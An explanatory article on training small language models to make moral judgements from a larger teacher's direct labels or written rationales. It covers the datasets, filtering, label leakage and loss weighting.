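# Training small models on larger models' rationales or on direct labels

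## Two ways to teach a small model to judge

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. The largest models can read a description of a situation and answer whether somebody acted wrongly, or whether a message is harmful, but they are expensive to run. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* that one model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory. Developers who want many such judgments cheaply therefore train a small model for that one task, often with a large model's help. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

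In label training, the student learns from direct labels, which are bare answers such as "wrong" or "acceptable". In rationale training, it also learns from rationales, which are short texts in which the teacher gives reasons for the answer. Rationales take more compute to produce and to train on, so the practical question is how much they improve the student. Moral judgement is a hard case for rationale training because people who agree on a verdict often disagree about the reason.

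### Next-token prediction, fine-tuning and prompting

Both methods use the same basic training process. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token at every position in a large body of text and adjust its parameters to reduce the error. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) call this self-supervised training, since the correct next token is the one that occurs in the text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of examples chosen for one task.

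The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For an input $x$ and a target text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the correct token, having seen the input and all the earlier target tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds about 0.11. Nothing in the formula refers to morality or to reasoning. Label training and rationale training differ only in what goes into $y$.

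The teacher's reasons usually come from chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. With just eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set what was then the best score on a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. Their aim was to improve the large model's answers, whereas distillation also keeps the steps as training text for a small model.

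### One moral item, two training texts

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, illustrate their data with an everyday case, a person reminding a coworker to pay for a car repair. The item carries three annotations:

- a label, "You should";
- a moral foundation, fairness;
- a rule of thumb, "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs."

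Moral foundations are the six categories into which a theory in social psychology sorts moral concerns. Care is about wanting others to be safe and well, and fairness is about equal or equitable treatment. Liberty covers freedom to decide for oneself, loyalty covers promises and obligations to a group, authority covers roles, duties and order, and sanctity covers purity and holiness.

In label training, the student sees this text (the situation is slightly shortened here):

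```
Situation: Reminding my coworker who crashed into my car to pay for the repair.
Ethical Judgment: You should.
```

The situation is the input and the verdict is the target. A longer version of the template used by Liu and colleagues inserts the foundation and the rule of thumb between the two lines, so the student must produce both before the verdict. Human annotators wrote those additions, but the rationales discussed here come from a teacher model.

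Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, show how to get one. They put a series of questions to a DeepSeek model: what actions the text mentions, what consequences those actions may have, which foundations the consequences touch, whether the actions uphold or violate those foundations, and what attitude the speaker takes. The last question discloses the correct judgement and asks for an explanation of it. The answers then go into the student's training text after a marker word. For the car item, the result might look as follows (the inference is an illustration in the pattern of those questions, not a model's output):

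```
Situation: Reminding my coworker who crashed into my car to pay for the repair.
Inference: The speaker asks a coworker to pay for damage that the coworker caused.
If the coworker pays, the cost falls on the person who caused the crash. If nobody
asks, the speaker may bear a loss without being at fault. Fairness requires people
to make good the damage they do, and the reminder upholds that.
Ethical Judgment: You should.
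```

The verdict is two words long and the inference is 55. Almost all of the loss now falls on the reasons.

The longer text also clarifies "You should", which is ambiguous in the short one. The phrase could be a verdict on the reminder, which is how Liu and colleagues describe their judgement labels, or the start of the rule about paying for repairs. Training on labels alone doesn't show the student which reading is correct.

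### What the labels record

Four datasets supply most of the moral items in this field. They all record human verdicts, but on different kinds of things.

The ambiguity in the car item comes from how Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) built *Social Chemistry 101*. They collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a corpus of short stories, and crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them. Each rule combines a judgement and an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Workers then annotated the rules and actions along 12 dimensions, including moral foundation, legality, cultural pressure and how many people would probably agree. A label therefore applies to an action named in a rule, and one situation can evoke several conflicting rules. Punching a friend who stole from you, for example, evokes a rule against injuring people and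 another that excuses wanting revenge. The dataset's scope is limited to English-speaking cultures in North America.

Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied the scheme to chatbots in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, or MIC, which holds 38,000 pairs of a question and a chatbot's reply, with 99,000 rules of thumb. Three annotators read each pair, and each wrote a rule and then marked whether the reply agrees with it, disagrees with it, or does neither. Because each label depends on the annotator's own rule, a single reply can get opposite labels. For example, one chatbot, asked about smoking marijuana illegally, replied that it smokes to relax. The reply agrees with the rule that trying recreational drugs is okay and disagrees with the rule that breaking the law is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues simplify by treating the label as a judgment of whether the reply is acceptable. They reduce the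 resulting error by keeping only the 26% of samples on which all annotators agreed. MIC's annotators all lived in the United States, and only a quarter of them leaned conservative.

ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, is the broadest of the four, with over 130,000 examples in five parts. What a label means depends on the part:

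| Part of ETHICS | What the label records |
|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | whether the narrator clearly should not have done the act |
| Deontology | whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty said to follow from a role, is reasonable |
| Justice | whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable |
| Virtue ethics | whether a character trait fits the person described |
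| Utilitarianism | which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it |

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided dilemmas. Workers relabelled each example, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. The longer commonsense items are Reddit posts that drew at least 100 votes, with 95% or more on one side. The writers came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and when annotators in India labelled the commonsense test items, they matched the recorded answers 93.9% of the time. In justice, deontology and virtue ethics, a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related examples correctly, so random guessing scores 6 to 8%, compared with 50% in the other two parts. An average over all five parts therefore combines scores with different chance levels.

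For *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers wrote text to fit the labels. Each worker picked a norm and wrote a seven-sentence story containing the norm, a situation, an intention, and two actions, one that respects the norm and one that breaks it, each with its consequence. The labels in the 12,000 stories record which action the writer meant to be moral under that norm. The label could often be predicted from the action's wording. A classifier that saw only an action reached 84% accuracy on stories with unfamiliar norms, and one that also saw the norm reached 92%. Adding the consequences raised accuracy to 99%, because writers had given good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could use the mood of the ending. Many rationales also describe consequences, and any method that adds such text risks revealing the label through its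 tone.

None of these labels is a moral fact, and in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) treat the majority label as a convenient point of comparison rather than ground truth. They collected new annotations of 500 ETHICS items from a pool of five people, who agreed with one another on 88% of verdicts. When the annotators judged an act wrong and picked the principles behind that verdict from a list of ten, their choices overlapped by only 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical selections. The two figures measure different things and the pool was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The figures for models matter more for distillation. Three leading commercial models overlapped with one another by 0.69 in their choice of principles, while people and models in general overlapped by 0.35. Even where every label matches, rationales from such a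 teacher may well be more uniform than the reasons people would give, and emphasise different principles.

### Delphi

The best-known attempt to train on moral labels at scale is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. At 11 billion parameters, Delphi was not small for its time, but it was trained almost entirely on labels. Its training set combined 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, most from Social Chemistry, with smaller shares from Moral Stories, ETHICS and a dataset on social bias. Delphi produced a yes or no, or a verdict of a few words. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

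*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of unseen items from the same collection, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples in its prompt. Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of the training data, which suggests that much of what it needed was already in the base model. These scores measure agreement with a crowd of mostly educated white Americans, whose judgements the researchers say they do not necessarily endorse as correct.

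Delphi's online demo drew more than four million queries, and the public did not use it as a survey instrument. Visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the site added a disclaimer within days and later added terms that users had to accept. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a system that gives ethical judgements is normative, even if its makers say it only describes opinion. The objection applies to any student model trained on the datasets above. Adding rationales does not remove the objection and may strengthen it, because a verdict with reasons reads more like advice.

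### Conditions of a fair comparison

To show that rationales help, an experiment needs three copies of the same student: one with no fine-tuning, one trained on labels, and one trained on rationales and labels for the same items. The first copy is needed because fine-tuning can make a model worse. On MIC, some of the label-trained students that Liu, Chen and colleagues tested scored below one in three, the accuracy expected from random guessing. The gap between such a student and a rationale-trained one combines the benefit of the rationales with any harm from the label training, and the two can be separated only by comparing both students with the copy with no fine-tuning.

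Even with all three in place, the comparison can be misleading if the two students' labels come from different sources. Hsieh and colleagues write a single loss for human labels and teacher-predicted labels, which can differ a good deal in quality. If one student learns from human labels and the other from a teacher's, the student with the better labels may do better whether or not the rationales help. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) addresses this by having one teacher answer every prompt twice, with its reasoning mode off for the direct answers and on for the reasoned ones. A model that reasons first may also reach a different and better answer, so the paper's conclusion that only the format varies is a little too strong. For moral items, a simpler remedy is to keep the human label for both students and ask the teacher only to explain it.

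The amount of text is harder to control. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) compares answer-only training with several kinds of reasoning-based training, using the same student, 4,000 questions, optimiser settings and number of training steps for each. The same number of steps can still mean different numbers of tokens. On the car item, each pass gives the label-trained student two words to learn from and the rationale-trained student 57. Researchers could give the label-trained student more passes, but it might memorise the items. They could instead give it more items, but then the two students would no longer see the same ones. Because both fixes have drawbacks, a result that holds with items matched and again with tokens matched deserves more trust than one that holds only with items matched.

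At test time, a student that writes out reasons before its verdict uses more computation per item than one that answers at once, and the extra computation may help however the student was trained. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 students on answers alone and tested them on two sets of difficult exam questions, with the model's built-in thinking mode off and then on. Switching the mode changed the scores far more than the variable under study, which was how much of the teacher's probability distribution over words the students had learned from. The training data contained no reasoning, so whatever the students wrote in thinking mode drew on abilities they already had. A label-trained student therefore needs testing both ways. For the car item, that means asking it for "You should" straight away, and also letting it write before it answers.

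## Getting usable rationales from the larger model

Training on labels requires only the dataset, while training on rationales also requires a rationale for every item. A developer with thousands of items can read only a few of those rationales. How the developer obtains them determines which items the small model trains on and whether the rationales support answers the larger model would have reached on its own.

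### From item to training text

The first step is to choose items. Liu and colleagues have 23,500 training items from MIC on which every annotator agreed, and the calculations below use that pool. Human labels are useful at this stage but not essential. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) also tested a version of its method in which the teacher supplied both the answers and the reasons. Without human labels, though, nobody can tell which of the teacher's answers are wrong.

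Next comes the prompt. For each task, Li and colleagues wrote the worked examples for a chain-of-thought prompt by hand, about ten items with the reasoning for each. For the car item, such a prompt might look as follows, with one worked example instead of ten:

```
Situation: Running the blender at 5am in a shared flat.
Reasoning: The noise will probably wake your flatmates, who have no say in it.
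Waiting two hours would be a minor inconvenience.
Ethical Judgment: You shouldn't.
```

Situation: Reminding my coworker who crashed into my car to pay for the repair.
Reasoning:
```

The worked examples influence the length and tone of everything the teacher writes, so they are worth checking. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had to correct a wrong answer in the ten examples they borrowed from earlier work. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, use no examples and only add "Let's think step by step" after the question. By contrast, Liu and colleagues specify in their questions to the teacher what the reasons must cover.

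A setting called temperature controls how often the teacher picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, it writes essentially the same rationale every time, so a developer who wants several different rationales for one item needs a higher setting.

Finally, a script discards any rationale whose final verdict differs from the human label. Developers of guard models filter reasoning in the same way. Li and colleagues threw out between 34% and 45% of the rationales GPT-3 wrote for three sets of commonsense questions. If an item has no rationale left, the developer can drop the item, sample again, or show the teacher the correct label and ask for a justification.

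### What correctness filtering leaves

The script checks only the final answer. This works well in arithmetic, where a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong answer. But when there are only a few possible answers, a teacher can reason badly and still choose the right one. Zelikman and colleagues warn that many poor rationales get through on yes-or-no questions, and they leave open how to filter these out.

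The problem could be serious for moral items. Asked directly, the DeepSeek model that Liu and colleagues use as a teacher matched the human label on 46.6% of judgements. If it did equally well on all 23,500 training items, the filter would keep about 10,950 of them and discard 12,550. There are three possible labels (agree, disagree and neutral), so some of the survivors would be lucky guesses. Suppose, crudely, that the teacher understands a share $k$ of the items and picks a label at random for the rest. Then

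$$k + \frac{1-k}{3} = 0.466,$$

which gives $k \approx 0.20$. About 4,700 of the surviving rationales would come from items the teacher understood and about 6,250 from guesses. Real teachers make systematic mistakes, and an item that the teacher always gets wrong contributes no lucky rationales, so the true share of guesses is probably lower. It is unlikely to be negligible.

The filter also changes which items the student is trained on. It keeps items that are easy for the teacher, or at least those where the teacher's answer happens to match the annotators' label. If the teacher seldom answers "neutral", for instance, the filter will remove most of the neutral items. The discarded items are also the ones where the human labels contain information that the teacher lacks. A comparison with label training is fair only if the developer gives the label-trained student the same 10,950 items.

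### Showing the teacher the answer

Label-conditioned rationales avoid this loss. Zelikman and colleagues called the technique "rationalization" and used it as a fallback in a system with no separate teacher. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote rationales for a set of questions, and the researchers kept those that led to correct answers. For each question the model got wrong, they marked the correct option in the prompt and asked again. They then removed the mark so that the model appeared to have found the answer unaided in the training text. They fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept, then repeated the cycle, using the improved model to write the rationales.

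On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, fine-tuning on labels gave 60.0% accuracy. Filtered rationales raised this to 68.8%, and adding rationalization raised it to 72.5%. The hinted rationales covered only 8.5% of the training questions, while the model had answered 78.2% without a hint. On grade-school mathematics, hinted rationales covered 0.5% of the questions, and accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. These results support using label conditioning to supplement filtering, but they provide little evidence about how well a training set of only label-conditioned rationales would work.

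Liu and colleagues go that far, disclosing the correct judgement for every item. With the numbers from the example above, the options compare as follows:

| Procedure | Items kept | Rationales written without the label | Rationales written with the label in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 10,950 | 10,950 | 0 |
| Filter, then show the label for the rest | 23,500 | 10,950 | 12,550 |
| Show the label for every item | 23,500 | 0 | 23,500 |

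One might expect filtering and label conditioning to produce the same kind of text, since both end with rationales for the correct answer. They don't. For an item $x$, a rationale $r$ and a label $y$, filtering yields samples from

$$p(r \mid x, y) \propto p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r),$$

where the probabilities are the teacher's own. A rationale is common in the filtered set if the teacher was likely to write it anyway and if, having written it, the teacher was likely to conclude $y$. A prompt that contains the label offers no such guarantee. It produces whatever the teacher writes when somebody asks it to defend $y$, including text that it would almost never write otherwise.

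For 12,550 items in the example, the developer asks the teacher to defend a verdict it would not have given. This is reasonable in mathematics, because a correct answer has a valid derivation even if the teacher failed to find it. A moral label, however, may rest only on the rule an annotator had in mind. For the MIC reply about smoking marijuana, a capable teacher could write a fluent defence of either label. Using only unanimous items makes such cases rarer, but the teacher's mistakes probably don't account for all 12,550 disagreements.

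### Labels that leak into the text

A teacher model that is shown the correct label may mention it in its rationale, and a student may learn to do the same. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave a teacher with 8 billion parameters 18,388 case histories with the correct diagnoses, and told it not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end. Its reasoning still included sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". A student with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on this reasoning, wrote such sentences in 33.9% of 2,000 test cases, although it had no access to the ground truth. The disease it named was wrong in 89.1% of those cases.

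The repair was a script that deleted the offending phrases before training and left the other words alone. In the myopathy case, the repaired text still includes the clinical signs and the observation that the symptoms fit the diagnosis. The student's accuracy rose from 17.2% to 19.6%, compared with 15.5% for the teacher working without the label. The leaked phrase did less damage than the unrepaired student's scores suggest. That student scored 2.7% on cases where it announced a false ground truth and 20.5% on cases where it didn't use the phrase. The repaired student scored only about 8 points higher than the unrepaired one on the first group, so many of those cases were evidently hard with or without the phrase.

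A developer can also use the prompt to try to prevent leaks. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), for example, shows the teacher the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, asks for two to five sentences of justification, and forbids "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and their synonyms in the explanation. A ban like this is harder to apply to ethics, because an honest reason for a negative verdict will often contain a word such as "harmful" or "unfair". Tone alone can also reveal a lot about the verdict, as the consequences in Moral Stories showed.

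Automatic scores may help to find rationales that leak the label, but the simplest score measures how much easier a rationale makes the label to predict. As *RORA* (2024) points out, a bad rationale can score very well by restating the label. *REV* (2022) describes an earlier correction by Hase and colleagues, called leakage-adjusted simulatability. A second model predicts the answer with and without the rationale. The evaluator averages the improvement separately for rationales that leak the label and for those that don't, then gives the two averages equal weight. This prevents leaky rationales from dominating the score just because there are many of them, although *RORA* cautions that widespread leakage may still overwhelm the correction.

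### Reasons made to fit

Deleting a phrase doesn't change how the teacher composed the rest of the rationale. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports a direct test in which the researchers told the teacher that a wrong answer was correct. The teacher adopted the wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 points above chance, whereas a teacher that worked the problem out for itself would mostly have ignored it. In one case where the correct option was C, the researchers gave A as the answer, and the teacher argued for A and ruled out the other options.

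*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a student does when its training solutions were written with the answer in view. Qwen3-8B solved 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once after being shown the answer and asked to reach it. The researchers kept only the correct solutions from each run and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set. On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1% and the other 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Filtering for correctness could not detect the difference between the two sets, because every solution in both ended in the right answer.

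Most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards the answer. When Lee and colleagues still showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the trained copy reached 90.7%, and two more neutral wordings brought it to 93.7% and 94.3%. Stating the answer early is a warning sign in a solution. A copy trained only on the answer-shown solutions that gave the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning scored 64.2%, while a copy trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Most of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the problems in the two groups.

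Label conditioning did not lower scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model picks an option without a long derivation. A moral verdict is also a choice among a few options, so label conditioning may do less harm there than in mathematics. This is an argument from analogy, since the study concerns mathematics and code, and the analogy is weaker when a student must reason through an unfamiliar moral situation, which is closer to derivation.

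For moral items, it is probably sensible to sample rationales without the label first and disclose it only where that fails, using a prompt that asks for an analysis before the comparison with the label. The questionnaire of Liu and colleagues suits this approach because the label first appears in the sixth question. A developer who sends the questions one at a time gets five answers that the label cannot have influenced, though the version that also supplies the annotated moral foundations gives the teacher a hint from the start. If the developer sends all six together, the teacher can see the label while answering every question.

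### Several rationales per item

A single rationale is a small sample of what a teacher could write about an item. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, write 30 rationales per question at a temperature of 1.0. They discarded those with wrong answers and trained OPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the rest. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on three tests of commonsense and elementary science:

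| Training text | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.0 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| One rationale per item | 68.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| Up to 30 rationales per item | 67.0 | 83.8 | 67.0 |

On OpenBookQA, a student trained on one rationale per item scored ten points lower than one trained on labels, and it beat the label-trained student only with the larger sample of rationales. On CommonsenseQA, the extra rationales didn't help. Increasing the number of rationales per item from 30 to 50 changed little on any of the tests. On CommonsenseQA, a student trained on rationales for 40% of the items beat one trained on labels for all of them. In a separate experiment on film reviews, the label-trained student was slightly ahead on ordinary test items, at 96.1% to 95.5%. When annotators had edited the reviews slightly, usually to reverse the correct answer, the rationale-trained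 student led by 92.0% to 81.6%.

It is less clear why the larger sample works. Li and colleagues tried several ways of cutting the set to five rationales per question. Choosing them for variety worked well, but a random five were often as good, and no selection matched the full set. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from having more training text.

Zelikman and colleagues got worse results when they sampled at higher temperatures instead of using hints. This produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and led to weaker models. The model that wrote their rationales was far smaller than GPT-3, which may explain the difference. Still, the DeepSeek teacher's record on moral judgements is a reason to take their result seriously. With three labels, a teacher that guesses at random will be right in about 10 of 30 attempts, so nearly every item will pass the filter, with about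 ten rationales that reached the correct label by chance. A developer could guard against this by keeping an item only if the teacher gets it right in a clear majority of attempts.

### Selecting rationales for a particular student

Once there are many rationales per item, the developer can be choosy. The method of Yan and colleagues, called MoRSD, selects in three stages. It removes enough wrong-answer rationales to bring the set up to a chosen accuracy. It then compares the remaining rationales for each question by their three-word sequences and discards near-duplicates until six are left. Of these it keeps the three with the lowest "rationale difficulty", a score that depends on the student:

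$$\mathrm{RD}(r, q) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid r, q)}{\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid q)}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the correct answer and PPL is the student's perplexity. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the student assigns to that answer. Suppose a student assigns the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.25 before reading a rationale and 0.80 afterwards. The perplexity falls from 4 to 1.25, and the score is 0.31. A low score means the rationale makes the answer easier for this student to produce.

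The weakness that *RORA* identifies applies here too. A rationale that only states the verdict might raise the probability to 0.99, for a score of 0.25, and the method would rank it as better. Something similar happens in a published example where the question is who holds which ball after three swaps. The lowest-scoring rationale assigns a ball to the wrong person halfway through but ends with the correct option, while the highest-scoring one ends with a wrong option.

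Yan and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6% over seven datasets with GPT-3 as the teacher and Flan-T5 models as students, but the gains are uneven. The student with 250 million parameters reached 99.6% accuracy on the ball-swapping task, up from 67.1% with ordinary rationale training, while the other seven tasks in the same comparison gained 2.2 points on average.

The same student gained 4.8 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions and the closest of these tasks to a moral verdict. In tests that removed one stage at a time for the smallest student, leaving out the difficulty score made no difference on StrategyQA, but leaving out the accuracy stage lowered performance by 3 points. The correctness of the final label also mattered, since replacing human labels with the teacher's own answers lowered the 250-million-parameter student from 65.7% to 61.7%. MoRSD shortens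 training but does not reduce the cost of using the teacher, because the developer has to generate the full pool of rationales before selecting from it.

### A small bank of reasoning paths

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, try to improve the rationales before the teacher writes them. They are concerned that a teacher solves similar problems in different ways, which gives a small student many patterns to learn at once. For example, an unconstrained teacher might find a speed to answer a question about distance travelled but set up a proportion for one about factory output, although both call for computing the rate and then multiplying.

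Their method, D-RPC, builds a bank of such step sequences, or paths. The teacher first assigns every question a category and a purpose, such as "compute unit rate". It then solves 5% of the questions and names the steps it used, and a clustering program groups the paths by purpose. For each training question, the system retrieves the most similar paths, and the teacher follows one of them or adapts it slightly. If a new path leads to a correct answer, the system later adds it to the bank. D-RPC takes about twice as many teacher queries as ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

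With GPT-5.1 as the teacher, D-RPC had the best average score over five tests of mathematics, science and commonsense. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 73.75% with D-RPC and 70.16% with the next-best method, while Qwen3 1.7B averaged 73.24% and 68.09%. On StrategyQA, D-RPC's advantage was less than one percentage point for Llama, and Qwen did better with another method.

The bank itself seems to explain little of this. Yang and colleagues ran a control with the same instructions and output format but no paths to choose from. The results for Qwen, in per cent, were:

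| Teacher's instructions | AQUA (multiple-choice mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of steps | 62.99 | 48.09 |
| D-RPC format, no paths supplied | 72.24 | 60.07 |
| Full D-RPC | 74.76 | 59.72 |

Supplying the paths made the rationales more uniform. On AQUA the teacher used 435 distinct paths with the bank and 4,495 without it, yet the student's accuracy differed by only 2.5 points, and on MATH the bank did not improve accuracy. Removing the rationales for the 25.2% of MATH training questions that the teacher got wrong raised the students' accuracy by less than a point, perhaps because it also removed a quarter of their training data.

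Liu and colleagues' questionnaire for moral judgement resembles a bank with a single path, since every rationale answers the same questions in the same order. A larger bank might add separate paths for topics such as promises or fair shares. Judging by the controls in D-RPC, a developer should first test whether a fixed format works as well, because it needs no extra queries to sort the items.

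## Training targets and loss functions

Once every item has a label and a rationale, the developer has to decide what text the student should learn to write, and how much each part of that text should count. Take the item about running a blender at 5am in a shared flat. Its label is the single word "Wrong", and its rationale is:

```
A blender is loud enough to wake everyone else in the flat. They lose sleep they
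cannot get back, while the person using it gains only a few minutes. Waiting until
seven would cost very little.
```

The arithmetic below counts each word as one token and ignores punctuation, although real models split text slightly differently. In the formulas, $x$ is the situation, $y$ is the label of $n$ tokens, and $r$ is the rationale of $m$ tokens. The blender item has a one-word label and a 36-word rationale, so $n = 1$ and $m = 36$.

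### Four arrangements of the same item

In label training, the target is the label alone:

```
Wrong
```

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At test time the student writes one token and stops.

Rationale-first training puts the reasons and the label into one text, in that order:

```
A blender is loud enough to wake everyone else in the flat. They lose sleep they
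cannot get back, while the person using it gains only a few minutes. Waiting until
seven would cost very little. Wrong
```

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale-first}} = -\frac{1}{m+n}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})\right]$$

The student now has to write all 37 tokens to reach its verdict. Training also differs from use, because the student learns to predict "Wrong" after the teacher's rationale but at test time has only its own, which may contain mistakes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of training on reasoning, describe how small early errors can grow along the chain until the answer is wrong. They still find this order the most widely used, because it lets a model break a complex problem into simpler ones.

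Label-first training reverses the order:

```
Wrong. A blender is loud enough to wake everyone else in the flat. They lose sleep
they cannot get back, while the person using it gains only a few minutes. Waiting
until seven would cost very little.
```

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label-first}} = -\frac{1}{m+n}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, y, r_{<t})\right]$$

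The student outputs the label before the rationale, so the developer can stop it after the first token, or let it continue if somebody wants the reasons. The label's part of this loss is the same as in label training, apart from its weight. The label can't depend on a rationale that comes after it, so training on rationales can improve labels only indirectly, by changing parameters used to generate both.

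Multi-task training makes two training examples out of each item. A prefix tells the student which output to write:

```
[label] Running the blender at 5am in a shared flat.
Wrong

[rationale] Running the blender at 5am in a shared flat.
A blender is loud enough to wake everyone else in the flat. They lose sleep they
cannot get back, while the person using it gains only a few minutes. Waiting until
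seven would cost very little.
```

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale counts relative to the label in the loss. At test time, the developer uses the label prefix and the model outputs one token.

| Set-up | What the student writes at test time | Tokens for the blender item |
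|---|---|---|
| Label training | the verdict | 1 |
| Rationale-first | the reasons, then the verdict | 37 |
| Label-first | the verdict, then the reasons if wanted | 1, or 37 with reasons |
| Multi-task | the verdict or the reasons, depending on the prefix | 1, or 37 over two runs |

Over a million items, a rationale-first student generates 37 million tokens, while the other three can generate as few as one million. The difference in speed depends on the hardware and the length of the reasoning. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* reports that models classifying in a single pass handled 96 to 142 times as many queries per second as the same models writing out their reasoning. Some guard models write out their reasoning only on request.

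The arrangements also differ in how they tie the reasons to the verdict. By the rules of probability,

$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r) = p(y \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, y),$$

so rationale-first and label-first training teach the same joint probability, split in two different ways. Multi-task training teaches $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(r \mid x)$ separately. Nothing in its loss penalises a student that answers "Wrong" under one prefix and excuses the blender under the other. Chen and colleagues note that such inconsistency is more common in multi-task training than in rationale-first training for this reason. For small models they favour label-first training, since users of such models tend to want quick answers and the models often make mistakes in their reasoning. That is a judgement about typical uses, and which order teaches the student more is a separate question for experiment.

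In a fifth arrangement, the student receives the rationale as part of its input. Hsieh and colleagues reject this because the teacher would have to write a rationale for every new item, which defeats the purpose of having a small model.

### How much the label counts

When a training program averages the loss over one sequence, every token has the same weight. The label of the blender item is one token of 37, so it carries 1/37 of the weight, or 2.7%. In the multi-task form with $\lambda = 1$, the program averages each part separately and then adds the two averages, so the label carries half. In general, the label's share is

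$$\frac{n}{n+m} \ \text{ in a single sequence, and } \ \frac{1}{1+\lambda} \ \text{ in the multi-task form.}$$

Doubling the length of the rationale would lower the label's share to 1/73 in the single-sequence form but leave it at half in the multi-task form. To reproduce the single-sequence weighting for the blender item with its original rationale, a developer would have to set $\lambda$ to 36 in the multi-task loss.

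The multi-task advantage depends on averaging the label and rationale losses separately. A developer who mixes label and rationale examples in one batch and averages the loss over all the tokens is back at about 1/37, even with the prefixes in place. This mistake is easy to make because averaging over the whole batch is a common default.

The weighting matters because users of a classifier care about the verdict, but the loss falls when the student improves on any token. Suppose the student raises the probability of "Wrong" from 0.5 to 0.9. In the single-sequence form, this lowers the loss by 0.016. The student could get the same reduction by leaving the verdict at 0.5 and raising the probability of each rationale token from 0.400 to 0.407. In the multi-task form with $\lambda = 1$, it would have to raise each of them from 0.40 to 0.72 to match the gain from the verdict. A single-sequence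 student can therefore steadily lower its loss while mostly learning the teacher's wording. A developer choosing among versions of the student saved during training should therefore compare their accuracy on held-out items, because the version with the lowest total loss may only be the best at reproducing that wording.

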